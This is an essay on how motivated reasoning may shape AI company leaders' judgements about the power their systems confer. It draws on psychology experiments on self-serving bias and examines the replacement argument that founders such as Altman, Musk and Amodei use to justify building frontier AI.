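# Motivated reasoning among AI developers about the power their systems confer

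## The power AI companies hold, and what motivated reasoning means

A handful of frontier AI companies train the world's most capable AI models. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; Meta; and several Chinese firms. These companies decide what their models will do and refuse to do, who may use them, and how soon the next ones come out. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic had not widely released its model Mythos. It let selected partners use the model to find and close security holes in software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*.

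The people who run AI companies gain money, standing and influence from them. They also judge, in essays, interviews and board meetings, whether it is right for them to have these things. That judgement can be distorted by what psychologists call motivated reasoning, in which a person weighs evidence to favour the conclusion they want while believing they are objective. Sincere, clever and well-informed people can do this too.

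### Four kinds of power

AI companies have power over information because so many people now put their questions to a single product. Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, reported in early November that, according to Adam Fry of OpenAI, ChatGPT had grown from one billion to 1.2 billion users in two months and now receives about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google. OpenAI has not explained how it compared the two query counts, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* points out, so the fifth is a rough figure. Even so, a company that decides how one product answers more than a billion people can influence what they believe.

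Single product releases are already affecting markets and work. In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Cowork plug-ins for sales and finance, and a trillion-dollar selloff in software stocks followed because investors suspected the tools could make much existing business software obsolete. Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, presents the episode as a sign of how few companies can now move the stock market.

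The evidence of power over governments is thinner. According to The State of AI, Anthropic spent part of 2026 trying to win over the US government with a cybersecurity model, Claude Mythos Preview, and a limited-access programme called Project Glasswing, while reportedly clashing with parts of the administration. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that AI executives met President Trump at the White House on September 29, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke at the United Nations Security Council the same month. So governments want these systems and consult the people who build them, but this falls short of dependence, in which a ministry would stop working if a company withdrew its model.

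The companies also set the pace of development, and their own products help them do it. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that every new Claude model "directly accelerates development of the next". It also said that Claude made more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) quotes both statements. Code is only one part of research, so the second figure doesn't measure Claude's share of overall progress. But if the first statement is right, a company with a strong model has a head start on the next one and can choose how much to use that advantage.

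### What the builders say about this power

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power". After discussing authoritarian governments, he wrote that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves". His reasons, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, are that AI companies control large datacenters, train the models, know best how to use them, and in some cases have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people, whom they could in principle "brainwash". Amodei admitted that this was awkward for the head of an AI company to say, and asked for a lot of scrutiny of how such companies govern themselves. He also called AI "such a glittering prize", worth trillions of dollars a year, that civilization will find it very hard to restrain.

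A month later, on an Indian investor's podcast, Amodei said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in the industry, which had come about "almost overnight, almost by accident". He said there was a certain randomness in who ended up leading these companies. Luck may well explain why one founder came out ahead of another, but not why any of them founded a company, raised the money and trained the models. *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence*, a commentary from the UIC Law Library, similarly criticizes Amodei for treating the commercial race as a force of nature in his January essay, when leaders like him choose to run it.

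In the same interview Amodei said that "warning about risks is not in our commercial interest", and attributed the warnings to a sense of responsibility. If the warnings do go against the company's interest, they suggest he is sincere, since people seldom argue against their own interest without meaning it. But calling a product dangerous also suggests to buyers and investors that it is powerful, and the warnings did not prevent a record-setting stock market debut nine months later. This evidence doesn't establish why Amodei spoke.

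*Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026) describes an August 2026 interview in which Altman voiced a related fear, that a handful of companies or people would control AI and nobody else would have a say. He said this might happen because some people are so frightened of AI escaping human control that they feel a need to protect the world and conclude that "we should trade off a lot of liberty for safety". Wheatley takes the remark as aimed at Amodei, who favours stronger regulation. Yet Altman himself runs one of those companies, OpenAI, which keeps its most powerful models closed, so outsiders cannot download or modify them.

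Dean Ball, a former White House staffer who now leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, has also raised this worry. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that dangerous "power imbalances" could follow if AI companies reached market values of $50 trillion. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) opened the team's blog with James Madison's question of whether "parchment barriers" can hold back "the encroaching spirit of power". The post gives Ball's own views, not the company's.

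### The dispute of November 2026

In November the argument shifted from which people should hold this power to whether people should keep it at all. Parekh (2026) explained in *AI* on November 20 that people in Silicon Valley were already using the word "handoverism" for the idea that humanity will, or should, hand control of its future to AI gently and by choice. Five days later, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources, that a version of this view is common inside Anthropic.

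Proponents of handing decisions to AI argue that if it can be shown to cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, a human who insists on making those decisions will cause harm that the AI would have avoided. Insisting would then be irrational, perhaps even unethical. They point to self-driving cars, and say that people ought to drive far less once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers. Critics reply that each such step makes the next one easier, until people have given up governing themselves. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said that if curing cancer meant losing "all agency and control and voice in the future", it was a terrible sales pitch.

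In a November 25 post, Amodei argued that self-government matters in itself, not only for the results it brings. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, where faster decisions would not justify the loss of self-determination. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Amodei called handing government to AI "a terrible idea" but had a "mixed" view of letting AI finish a particular job, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Amodei accepted that there may need to be limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors, but did not say where to set them.

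The distinction is sensible, though some of Amodei's earlier remarks don't fit neatly on either side of it. In a February interview with *The New York Times*, he argued for handing decisions to AI where lives and safety are at stake, but also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decide worse. His November post cited his past writing in favour of democratic oversight and, as The Straits Times observed, did not address the remarks that had started the row. He could have written such a post because his memory favoured the convenient parts of his record, or because he was correcting an unfair headline.

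Castro thinks the executives may differ less in practice than in rhetoric. Amodei made a similar point more sharply, accusing unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning." He said they repeat slogans about human control but build the same products as everyone else. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him about the slogans. Mills found AI leaders who privately disliked talk of a handover because they feared it would feed a public backlash. Either position can help a company commercially. Companies that train AI gain if society gives it authority, and if voters are frightened, a company gains by promising that AI will remain a tool. But Amodei's charge, if true, is that his rivals say what sells, which is a different failing from motivated reasoning.

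### What motivated reasoning is

The standard account of motivated reasoning comes from the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people are more likely to reach conclusions they want to reach, but only if they can construct seemingly reasonable justifications for them. Kunda used "motivation" to mean any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while someone with a directional goal wants a particular answer. Both goals work by influencing which beliefs and methods a person brings to the problem, and one person can have both at once.

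A person with a directional goal searches memory for facts and rules that would support the desired conclusion, and may combine them into new theories. Kunda's example is a student who wants to believe they will succeed academically. The student recalls past successes more readily than failures, and perhaps works out why their personality suits academic work. Each step can be reasonable on its own, but the student doesn't notice that they have consulted only part of what they know, or that with a different wish they might have built an equally good case for the opposite conclusion. Kunda borrows Pyszczynski and Greenberg's phrase for this, saying that people maintain an "illusion of objectivity".

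The need for a justification also limits what people can convince themselves of, and they often accept unwelcome conclusions when the arguments are strong. Aiming for accuracy can reduce bias too. In studies that Kunda reviews, people who expected to have to justify their judgements to others showed several biases less strongly, but only when they learned of this before they saw the evidence.

*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) found that researchers had repeatedly replicated the basic effect of motivated reasoning over more than three decades, across different topics and study designs. The evidence is clearest for how people evaluate information once they have it. The evidence that people selectively remember what suits them is weaker. A meta-analysis found only a small effect, which varied considerably between studies.

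### One founder, five routes

Suppose a founder has ten test reports on her company's new model, seven reassuring and three alarming, and she recommends to her board that the company train a larger one. She could have reached that recommendation in several ways.

She might be lying. In that case, she has read the alarming reports and thinks they are right, but tells the board that the tests went well, knowing that she doesn't believe it.

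It might be an honest error. She read all ten reports with equal care, but a fault in the testing software hid a serious problem. She would have made the same mistake about a competitor's model.

Or she is responding to incentives. She has no settled view on the danger. She signs because her investors will replace her if she delays, and she would admit as much to a friend. If the investors changed their minds, she would change her decision the same afternoon without having to revise any belief.

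A selection effect would be different again. In that case, the founder would have considered the question fairly and concluded that models like this are safe to build long before she had a company or any stake in one. Friends who concluded otherwise would have gone into other work. Her belief would explain how she came to have the stake, and many founders could agree with her without any of them having distorted the evidence.

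If her reasoning is motivated, she goes through the three alarming reports line by line, asks for repeat tests, and finds a real flaw in each. She reads the seven reassuring reports in an hour and misses the same flaws in two of them because she is not looking for any. She tells the board, truthfully, that she has never checked anything so carefully. If the reports had described a rival's model, she might have found the three alarming ones decisive.

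Real people mix these routes, and pay or prestige can influence what they believe as well as what they do. Her recommendation may also be correct, since bad reasoning can lead to a true conclusion. The board sees the same recommendation in every case. Psychologists face a similar problem, which they call observational equivalence. What people want to be true is often what they already believed, so either could explain a biased judgment. Hutmacher and colleagues describe one attempt to separate the two. Celniker and Ditto asked people whether they thought a policy worked and, separately, whether they supported it, then had them rate the methods of an invented study, some without knowing its results. Beliefs and wishes both contributed to the bias. Separate questions may not distinguish them, though, since people may believe something because they want it to be true.

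### Why power is a hard case

A financial stake is at least easy to see, and it can be given away. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief says claims that he wants humans to ‘surrender’ to AI* (2026) includes a photograph of Amodei at the opening ceremony on November 19, 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading. Anyone can ask what an executive's holding is worth. Amodei and Anthropic's six other cofounders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth.

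Power over a technology also brings the benefit of being the person who does the good, which no such pledge covers. A founder who believes that AI could cure diseases or end in catastrophe, and who can influence how it turns out, has about as important a life as anyone could wish for. To the founder, this benefit feels like a duty, and people do not usually think to declare a duty as a conflict of interest.

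Psychological research gives some reason to take this kind of stake seriously. Hutmacher and colleagues consider relevance to a person's self-image the most plausible single predictor of how strongly they will reason towards what they wish were true, though they want more research before treating it as the whole explanation. Telling a founder that the company should not have its power threatens both their income and their idea of themselves as a good person. The evidence on whether it should is also ambiguous, and motivated reasoning seems to be most common where people can easily interpret the evidence to suit themselves. Someone who wrongly thinks they are a fine athlete will find out at the next race. But someone who believes they are the right person to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, may wait years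 for a comparable test, and by then they will have already made the decision.

A moral stake can also motivate accuracy. A founder who wants the technology to turn out well has a strong reason to find out whether the plan is sound, and this accuracy goal may outweigh the desire to protect their self-image. Critics can have the same kind of stake. A critic who has spent a career warning about AI companies also has a self-image to protect, and would find it just as hard to discover that the companies had been right.

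## How having a stake changes what a person believes

A stake can affect a person's belief when they decide what evidence to look for, test what they find, recall it later, or decide they have seen enough. The founder with ten test reports went wrong when testing the evidence, but people can also go wrong at the other points, often without making any single mistake that a colleague would notice.

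### From search to conclusion

People tend to look for information that agrees with what they want to be true. Hutmacher and colleagues report this pattern in the news people read, in whom they spend time with, and even in how clinical psychologists make diagnoses. Its strength varies a lot between studies. Someone who seeks out unwelcome information isn't necessarily being fair, either. In research on stereotypes, highly prejudiced people paid close attention to facts that contradicted the stereotype so that they could explain them away. Similarly, a founder who reads all of her company's critics may be doing so to learn from them or to prepare her replies.

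People may examine unwelcome findings harder than welcome ones, as the founder did with her test reports. They may also switch standards. Hutmacher and colleagues give the example of someone who compares a politician they like with other politicians, but a politician they dislike with how politicians ought to behave. Anyone judging an AI company's safety record has the same choice. Its staff can compare the record with those of its rivals, while its critics can compare it with what safe development would require, and each comparison is reasonable on its own.

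Memory has a smaller effect, and its direction is harder to predict. A person may forget something embarrassing about a politician they support, or remember it very well because they have worked out an excuse for it.

Deciding when to stop looking can greatly bias a person's conclusion even if they read every result correctly. Suppose a company can run up to ten safety tests, and each is as likely to come out well as badly. If the company always runs all ten, good results will outnumber bad ones about 38% of the time. If it stops as soon as good results are ahead, it will finish with more good results than bad about 75% of the time, without hiding or misreading anything. A board that knew the company's rule for stopping would give little weight to the good results being ahead.

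### What a small tilt does to a belief

Simple arithmetic shows how far weighing evidence unequally can change a person's belief. In this example, a person starts out thinking a project is 50% likely to be safe, which is odds of 1 to 1. They then receive ten signals of equal strength, five in favour and five against. If they weigh the signals fairly, each one in favour doubles the odds and each one against halves them, so they end back at 50%.

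Now suppose the person wants the project to be safe and gives each unwelcome signal half its proper weight. On a logarithmic scale of the odds, where a doubling is one step up and a halving is one step down, each unwelcome signal now moves the person only half a step down. It divides the odds by the square root of 2, about 1.41, instead of by 2. Five steps up and two and a half steps down leave odds of 2^2.5, or about 5.7 to 1, which is a probability of about 85%. The person has become confident that the project is safe, even though they counted all ten signals and the evidence supports neither side.

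| Signals | Fair weighing | Unwelcome signals at half weight |
|---|---|---|
| 5 for, 5 against | 50% | 85% |
| 10 for, 10 against | 50% | 97% |
| 5 for, 10 against | 3% | 50% |

More evidence makes the problem worse if the person keeps applying the same discount. A discount of one tenth would raise their confidence to only 59% after ten evenly split signals, but to 97% after a hundred. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, found something similar in simulated wage bargaining, where people who received more background information made more self-serving judgements of what was fair.

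Real people may not apply a constant discount, and psychologists disagree about where in the process any discount enters. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a dispute over whether people adjust their beliefs more after good news than after bad. Some critics think the apparent asymmetry is a statistical artefact of the studies' design. Others think people have no control over the final adjustment, and that the bias comes from how they chose and examined the evidence beforehand. The arithmetic is the same wherever the discount enters, as long as the unwelcome evidence ends up counting for less.

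### One case file, two sides

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues, 1995) reports the best-known experiment on this kind of bias. Pairs of people received 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. One person played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and both knew they had received identical papers. A judge had already awarded $30,560 based on the same materials, but the players did not know this figure.

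In the experiment described in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor 2006), each player guessed the judge's award, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000 of it, and said what settlement a neutral third party would consider fair. The pair then had 30 minutes to agree on a payment. Every $10,000 in the case was worth $1 in real money. Each five minutes without a deal cost both sides $5,000 in imaginary legal fees, and if time ran out, the judge's award applied. So both players had good reason to guess accurately and settle early.

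The experimenters varied only when players learned which side they were on. Some learned it before they read the file. Others learned it after they had read the file and made both judgements, just before the bargaining began.

When players knew their side before predicting the award, motorcyclists predicted $18,555 more, on average, than drivers did, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When players learned their side after predicting, motorcyclists predicted $6,936 less than drivers did, and only 6% of pairs failed to settle. This reversed gap must be due to chance, because the players didn't yet know their side. The $18,555 gap is therefore a better estimate of the bias than the $25,491 difference between the two groups.

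This is an example of self-serving bias, the tendency to judge as fair or true what benefits oneself. The players who learned their side late had just as much money at stake, but they had already formed a view of the case. Autor's explanation is that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to revise an unbiased estimate they have already made. If so, it matters a great deal whether someone studied the risks of AI before or after joining a company that builds it.

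In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) later used the same lawsuit with MBA students, whose results counted towards their course grades. Among pairs who received no special help, 35% failed to settle, and the two sides' predictions were $21,783 apart. The paper also describes an older study by Messick and Sentis, who asked people what to pay someone for ten hours' work if a colleague had received $25 for seven hours. People who imagined that they had worked the ten hours themselves thought $35.24 was fair. Those who imagined that the other person had worked them thought $30.29 was fair, a modest difference that did not require anyone to deny a fact.

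A replication weakens the case somewhat, though it seems to cast more doubt on the size of the effect than on its direction. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Again, fewer pairs settled when players knew their side before reading, and a self-serving weighting of the legal arguments accounted for the whole effect. But the effect was much smaller than in 1995, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data gave most of the credibility to a model with no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still judged the replication successful.

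### Wanting to win, or just arguing?

These experiments leave it unclear whether players believed what they wanted to, or whether taking a side was enough to change how they read the evidence. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, studied 391 law students who argued a real insider-trading case in class. Some represented the government, some represented the defendant, and others acted as judges. More than half of the government's advocates predicted that the government would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of the defendant's. The judges fell in between. Most of the students had learned their side no more than 40 minutes earlier, and they gained nothing if their side's legal position was right.

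Spamann doubts that motive causes the bias, because other research has found that the bias persists after people give up the role and no longer have a reason to favour it. People may instead fit the evidence into a single coherent story, which then seems true whether or not it still helps them. Instructions to be impartial don't necessarily prevent this. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes a study by Simon, Stenstrom and Read in which participants investigated a university cheating case on behalf of either the university or the student. The researchers told participants to be fair and objective, but the participants' judgements still leaned towards their own side.

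If the bias comes from wanting a conclusion to be true, a founder might reduce it by selling her shares. If it comes from arguing for that conclusion, she would have to stop making the company's case, which is a large part of her job.

### Persuading oneself in order to persuade others

The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers suggested that people deceive themselves partly because sincere belief makes them more convincing to others. *Deception and Self-Deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2016; final version 2019) reports a laboratory test of this idea. The researchers gave 288 people an intelligence test, then told half of them that they could earn €15 by convincing interviewers that they had done well. Before the interviews, everyone privately estimated their chance of being in the top two of their group of four, and could earn money for an accurate answer.

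People who expected to persuade someone put their chance of being in the top two of their group at 62.0% on average, against 57.8% for the rest. Exactly half of the participants were in the top two, so both averages were too high, but expecting to persuade someone increased the overestimate. The difference is no longer statistically significant if one participant who answered 5% is left out. A follow-up with 400 people found a larger difference, 60.8% against 54.4%.

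The extra confidence helped candidates persuade interviewers. Before the interviews, the experimenters gave each candidate a hint about their result that was sometimes wrong, so some people became more confident by chance. For every percentage point of added confidence, interviewers rated the candidate's chances about a third of a point higher. But Schwardmann and van der Weele found that the advantage disappeared when they told interviewers to watch for lies.

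Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) likewise found that people who had to persuade others became more confident, and that their confidence made them more persuasive. But in *The ego is no fool*, Burro and Castagnetti (2024) reported that motivated beliefs were absent in strategic interactions.

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied the question at four international debating competitions instead of in a laboratory. The 473 debaters came from 58 countries and argued 19 motions on subjects such as free movement in Europe and the regulation of technology companies. The organisers assigned sides at random, so any difference in belief between the sides came from the assignment, not from the debaters' earlier opinions. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare, then answered one survey just before speaking and another after the debate.

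After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters on opposite sides differed by about 7 percentage points on how likely relevant factual claims were to be true, with each side favouring the claims that helped it. They also differed by about 6 points on how likely the side in favour of the motion was to win in other rooms, where their own skill made no difference. Hearing the other side's arguments for an hour did not reliably narrow either gap, although the debaters could list more of those arguments afterwards. About four fifths of the post-debate gap in factual beliefs remained the next day.

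These effects are real but modest. Schwardmann and colleagues put them at about 21% of the average in comparable laboratory studies, measured in standard deviations. They suggest the difference arises because journals prefer to publish large effects, and laboratory researchers may choose topics likely to produce them. On the same scale, the average effect in Hippel and Hoeppner's replication was about half of the original. But the gap over facts was still larger than the 4 to 5 point gap associated with the debaters' own political leanings.

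Part of the gap arose because debaters searched harder for arguments for their own side and did not allow for this when they judged the facts. Founders who pitch to investors, potential recruits and government ministers also search for arguments for one side, as do campaigners who argue for stopping AI development.

### Belief as something people value

The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole have tried to explain why people keep beliefs that the evidence doesn't support. In papers including *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002) and *Identity, Morals, and Taboos* (2011), they treat a belief as an asset. It can make a person feel better about themselves or their future. It can also keep them working, since someone with weak willpower may finish a long project only if they overestimate their chances. Confidence may also help them persuade others, as the interview experiment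 suggests.

The harm comes from acting on a false picture. An overconfident person takes on projects that will fail and ignores warnings they should heed. In the simplest version of the model, a person sets bad news aside when they would lose more from the drop in comfort and motivation than from the mistakes they will make by ignoring it.

Bénabou and Tirole add a complication, which is that people may know roughly what they are like. Suppose a person receives no bad news with probability *q*, and otherwise receives some and suppresses it with probability *s*. Later, they find no bad news in their memory. If they know their own habits, the probability that there really was none is

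*r* = *q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*s*).

Suppose the chance that news is good, *q*, is 50%, and a person suppresses half of their bad news. When they remember no bad news, the chance that the news was good, *r*, is 67%. If they suppress all of their bad news, *r* is 50%, so they learn nothing from remembering none. A person who fully understood this would get little comfort from deceiving themselves, so self-deception works best on people who underestimate how much of it they do. Such people seem to be common. When Babcock and colleagues told mock litigants about self-serving bias in earlier work, the litigants expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think that they themselves were immune.

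The model also predicts that people will form more accurate beliefs when being wrong has worse consequences for them. The evidence is mixed. In the debating study, raising the prize for an accurate answer from €5 to €50 had no clear effect on the bias. This was a weak test, because even with the larger prize the debaters' bias cost them only about €2 on average. Of the earlier studies that Schwardmann and colleagues cite, one supports the prediction and two found no effect.

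If the prediction is right, people should be more realistic when they bear the consequences of their own mistakes. A founder who is wrong about next quarter's revenue soon suffers for it. If she is wrong about a risk that her company imposes on the whole world, she bears only a small part of the harm, perhaps not for years, while she enjoys the benefits of her optimism every day. Under this model, the same person would therefore be realistic about sales but wishful about safety. The exception is a catastrophe that she believes could kill her and her family, because she has a strong personal reason to be right about it.

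### Whether intelligence or expertise protects

Clever people are better at spotting flaws in bad arguments, but also at building bad arguments that look good. Research has not settled which matters more. Hutmacher and colleagues cite studies in which people with stronger scientific reasoning, or a more open-minded style of thinking, showed less motivated reasoning. In other studies, people used the same abilities to rationalise what they already thought. Some recent work has found no stable differences between individuals in motivated reasoning. Nobody can safely assume that a brilliant founder is more or less biased than average.

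Expertise seems to reduce some kinds of bias. Debaters with more years of experience showed about half as much bias in their factual beliefs as the others, but were just as biased in their confidence that their side would win. *More Than a Feelin'* (Knutson et al., 2015) describes evidence that psychological experts' risk scores lean towards the side they think has hired them, even though their profession expects them to be neutral.

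Experience can correct a bias only if it shows people that they have one. Babcock and colleagues doubt that trials do this for lawyers. A lawyer who keeps winning less than expected may need many such disappointments before blaming their own judgement rather than the judges. AI researchers get quick, clear feedback on whether a model runs or a benchmark score improves. They get no such feedback on whether their company's existence makes the world safer, so their skill at technical questions may give them unearned confidence about this one.

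### From students to founders

Most of these experiments used students, short sessions and small sums. Autor's reasons for caution about the lawsuit experiments include the participants' inexperience, the low stakes and the chance that participants guessed what the researchers wanted. A founder may have billions of dollars and a life's work at stake, which could strengthen both her wish for a particular answer and her wish for the right one.

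Studies outside the laboratory suggest the same thing, though less clearly. In one study that Schwardmann and colleagues cite, squatters received legal title to their land through a nearly random process, and those who received it came to view markets more favourably than those who did not. This is probably the closest parallel to a founder's situation, since gaining property changed people's views of the system that gave it to them. But owning land might also have taught the squatters something true about markets. In another study, managers misremembered feedback on their past performance in ways that kept them overconfident.

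*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, and reports self-serving judgements of fairness there too. The researchers asked each side which other districts offered a fair comparison for pay. As Autor points out, the negotiators may have answered strategically, and they were not randomly assigned to their sides.

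A study of 2,054 lawsuits, hosted by the Contra Costa County Bar Association, found that parties were often wrong to reject a settlement. But it covered only disputes that went to judgment, and people who misjudge their prospects are more likely to end up in court. Founders are also a selected group, and some of their optimism may predate their stake.

Founders also argue for their companies for years, while the debaters moved by several points in 15 minutes. There is no good experimental estimate of what a decade of advocacy does to a person, and the evidence doesn't justify assuming that the effect grows in proportion to time. In Spamann's classes, students who had known their side for five days were less biased than those who had known it for half an hour. But Spamann did not assign these periods at random, and the five-day group had also read more of the court's opinion, so other differences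 could explain the result.

The experiments make it likely that having a stake shifts people's beliefs on average, even when they are sincere and highly skilled. They can't show how far any particular founder's beliefs have shifted. A shift as small as the debaters' would hardly affect someone who was already almost certain, but it could sway someone who was almost evenly split on whether to build at all. The same is true of someone almost evenly split on whether to join a campaign against building, whose salary and friends may soon depend on the answer.

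## The argument that someone worse would build it anyway

Several people who run AI companies have said that the technology could end in catastrophe. To justify building it, they often use the replacement argument, which is that refusing to build something is pointless or harmful because someone else, perhaps worse, will build it. It has three premises:

1. Someone will build the technology whatever we do.
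2. We would build it more safely, or use it better, than whoever would lead without us.
3. Our joining won't speed up the race enough to cancel out that benefit.

If all three premises are true, a founder who stays out makes a catastrophe more likely for the sake of a clear conscience. The argument can therefore make founders feel obliged to do what they would like to do anyway. That doesn't make it wrong, but each premise is a forecast that nobody can check at the time, and founders are assessing themselves when they judge that they would do it better.

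### How founders have made the argument

On May 25, 2015, about six months before OpenAI's launch, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. His answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. Musk replied that this was "probably worth a conversation". The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

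In the email, Altman doesn't explain why Google would be worse or consider whether a new rival would make Google hurry. But it was a short late-night message, and he gave more of his argument in June. He said that safety would be "a first-class requirement", that the technology would empower individuals, and that researchers' pay would not depend on what they built, which "should eliminate some of the conflict". Altman had therefore thought about how money might distort his staff's judgement. He also proposed that five people, including himself and Musk, should decide what was good for the world whenever that wasn't obvious, but he suggested no similar protection against their enjoying that role.

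OpenAI was racing DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, from the start. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make OpenAI's recruits massive counteroffers, and he asked to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. By February 2016 Musk wanted a "high sense of urgency" and a significant result within six to nine months. If DeepMind won, he wrote, it would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". These messages describe two laboratories bidding for the same scientists, and OpenAI hurrying because it feared DeepMind, though they don't measure how much OpenAI sped Google up.

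OpenAI's founders also changed their minds about openness, which was supposed to help make them better than Google. In his draft of the launch announcement, Musk had promised to spread AI technology as broadly as possible. Three weeks after the launch, a correspondent warned him that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, another founder, replied that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, though sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup". A good safety argument may simply have persuaded them. But a company that plans to keep its science to itself is more like Google than the one they had announced, and they didn't discuss whether this weakened the case for having a second company.

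Musk gave a more basic version of the argument in June 2025, after founding another AI company, xAI. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes him as saying that he had dragged his feet on AI and humanoid robots because he didn't want to make *Terminator* real. Then he realised that it was "happening whether I do it or not", and decided he would rather be a participant than a spectator. The best case for this is that holding back had achieved nothing. But Musk had helped found OpenAI ten years earlier, so he had hardly been a spectator, and in this remark he didn't claim that he would build AI better than anyone else. Without that claim, the argument implies at most that taking part does no extra harm. In another remark quoted there, Musk said AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that even if it wasn't, he would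 "at least like to be alive to see it happen". This is a poor example of motivated reasoning, because he states a preference openly rather than disguising it as a judgement about what is best.

### The race to the top

Dario Amodei has made the fullest case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic had looked for a "middle way" by trying to show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he stated directly that a company run this way could make AI less dangerous overall than if the company had never existed.

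Amodei calls this process a "race to the top". He says this means setting an example that competitors then have commercial reasons to follow, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Competitors can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and they may have to match its practices to attract the best staff. When a recruit accepts a job because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, he gave the example of mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. He said Anthropic had funded this research for about four years without commercial value and published all of it so that others could benefit.

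This is a stronger argument than Altman's of 2015, because the company doesn't have to win. If its rivals copy its safety methods, the world is safer even when one of them leads. Amodei is also more open about the drawback. He admits that the race to the top works better for a company in the lead, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this tension, that it has often given up revenue or part of its lead, and that its record supports the strategy overall. That record is mostly his own account of how competitors reacted, and he is also the one judging it. A rival that adopts a practice to win over recruits may not make its models any safer.

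Amodei still thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he believes safe AI is possible, but he adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Few people who use the replacement argument name anything that would make them stop. However, Anthropic itself would judge whether the condition had been met, and the condition is demanding. A founder could come to think that safe AI was unlikely, or that Anthropic was failing to build it, without concluding that it was impossible.

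Critics have noticed that the rival named in this argument changes. *Making Sense of the Death Race* complains that AI researchers now say China will build the technology first if they don't, which "isn't what they said when OpenAI began". Altman's email did name Google. If the rival changes while the conclusion stays the same, the founders may have started from the conclusion. But the world also changed between 2015 and 2026, and a founder who never updated the list of competitors would be reasoning badly. The critics add that anyone who truly feared both outcomes would at least raise the idea of an international treaty. This was a fair test in 2025, and Amodei has since partly passed it by calling for the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls.

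Coordination could make the first premise false. In *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, Umoh (2026) points out that the limits Amodei proposed in September depend on the whole industry agreeing to them, and reports that Altman also favoured pacing development and hinted at talks between the leading companies. If each company races only because the others will, they could all slow down together even though none can safely do so alone. A founder who sincerely makes the replacement argument should therefore badly want such an agreement, even one that takes away the founder's own lead.

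### Putting numbers on it

Suppose that the existing AI companies carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, and that a more careful newcomer would carry 10%. If the newcomer enters, it has a 30% chance of leading, and the extra competition adds 4 percentage points of risk whoever leads. The total risk is then

0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20% + 4% = 21%.

Without the newcomer, the risk was 20%. So a company that really is twice as safe as its rivals has made the world slightly more dangerous by entering. But if its founders rate their own risk at 5%, they will calculate

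0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 20% + 4% = 19.5%

and conclude that they ought to enter. The rivals, the technology and the race are the same in both calculations, and only the founders' opinion of themselves has changed.

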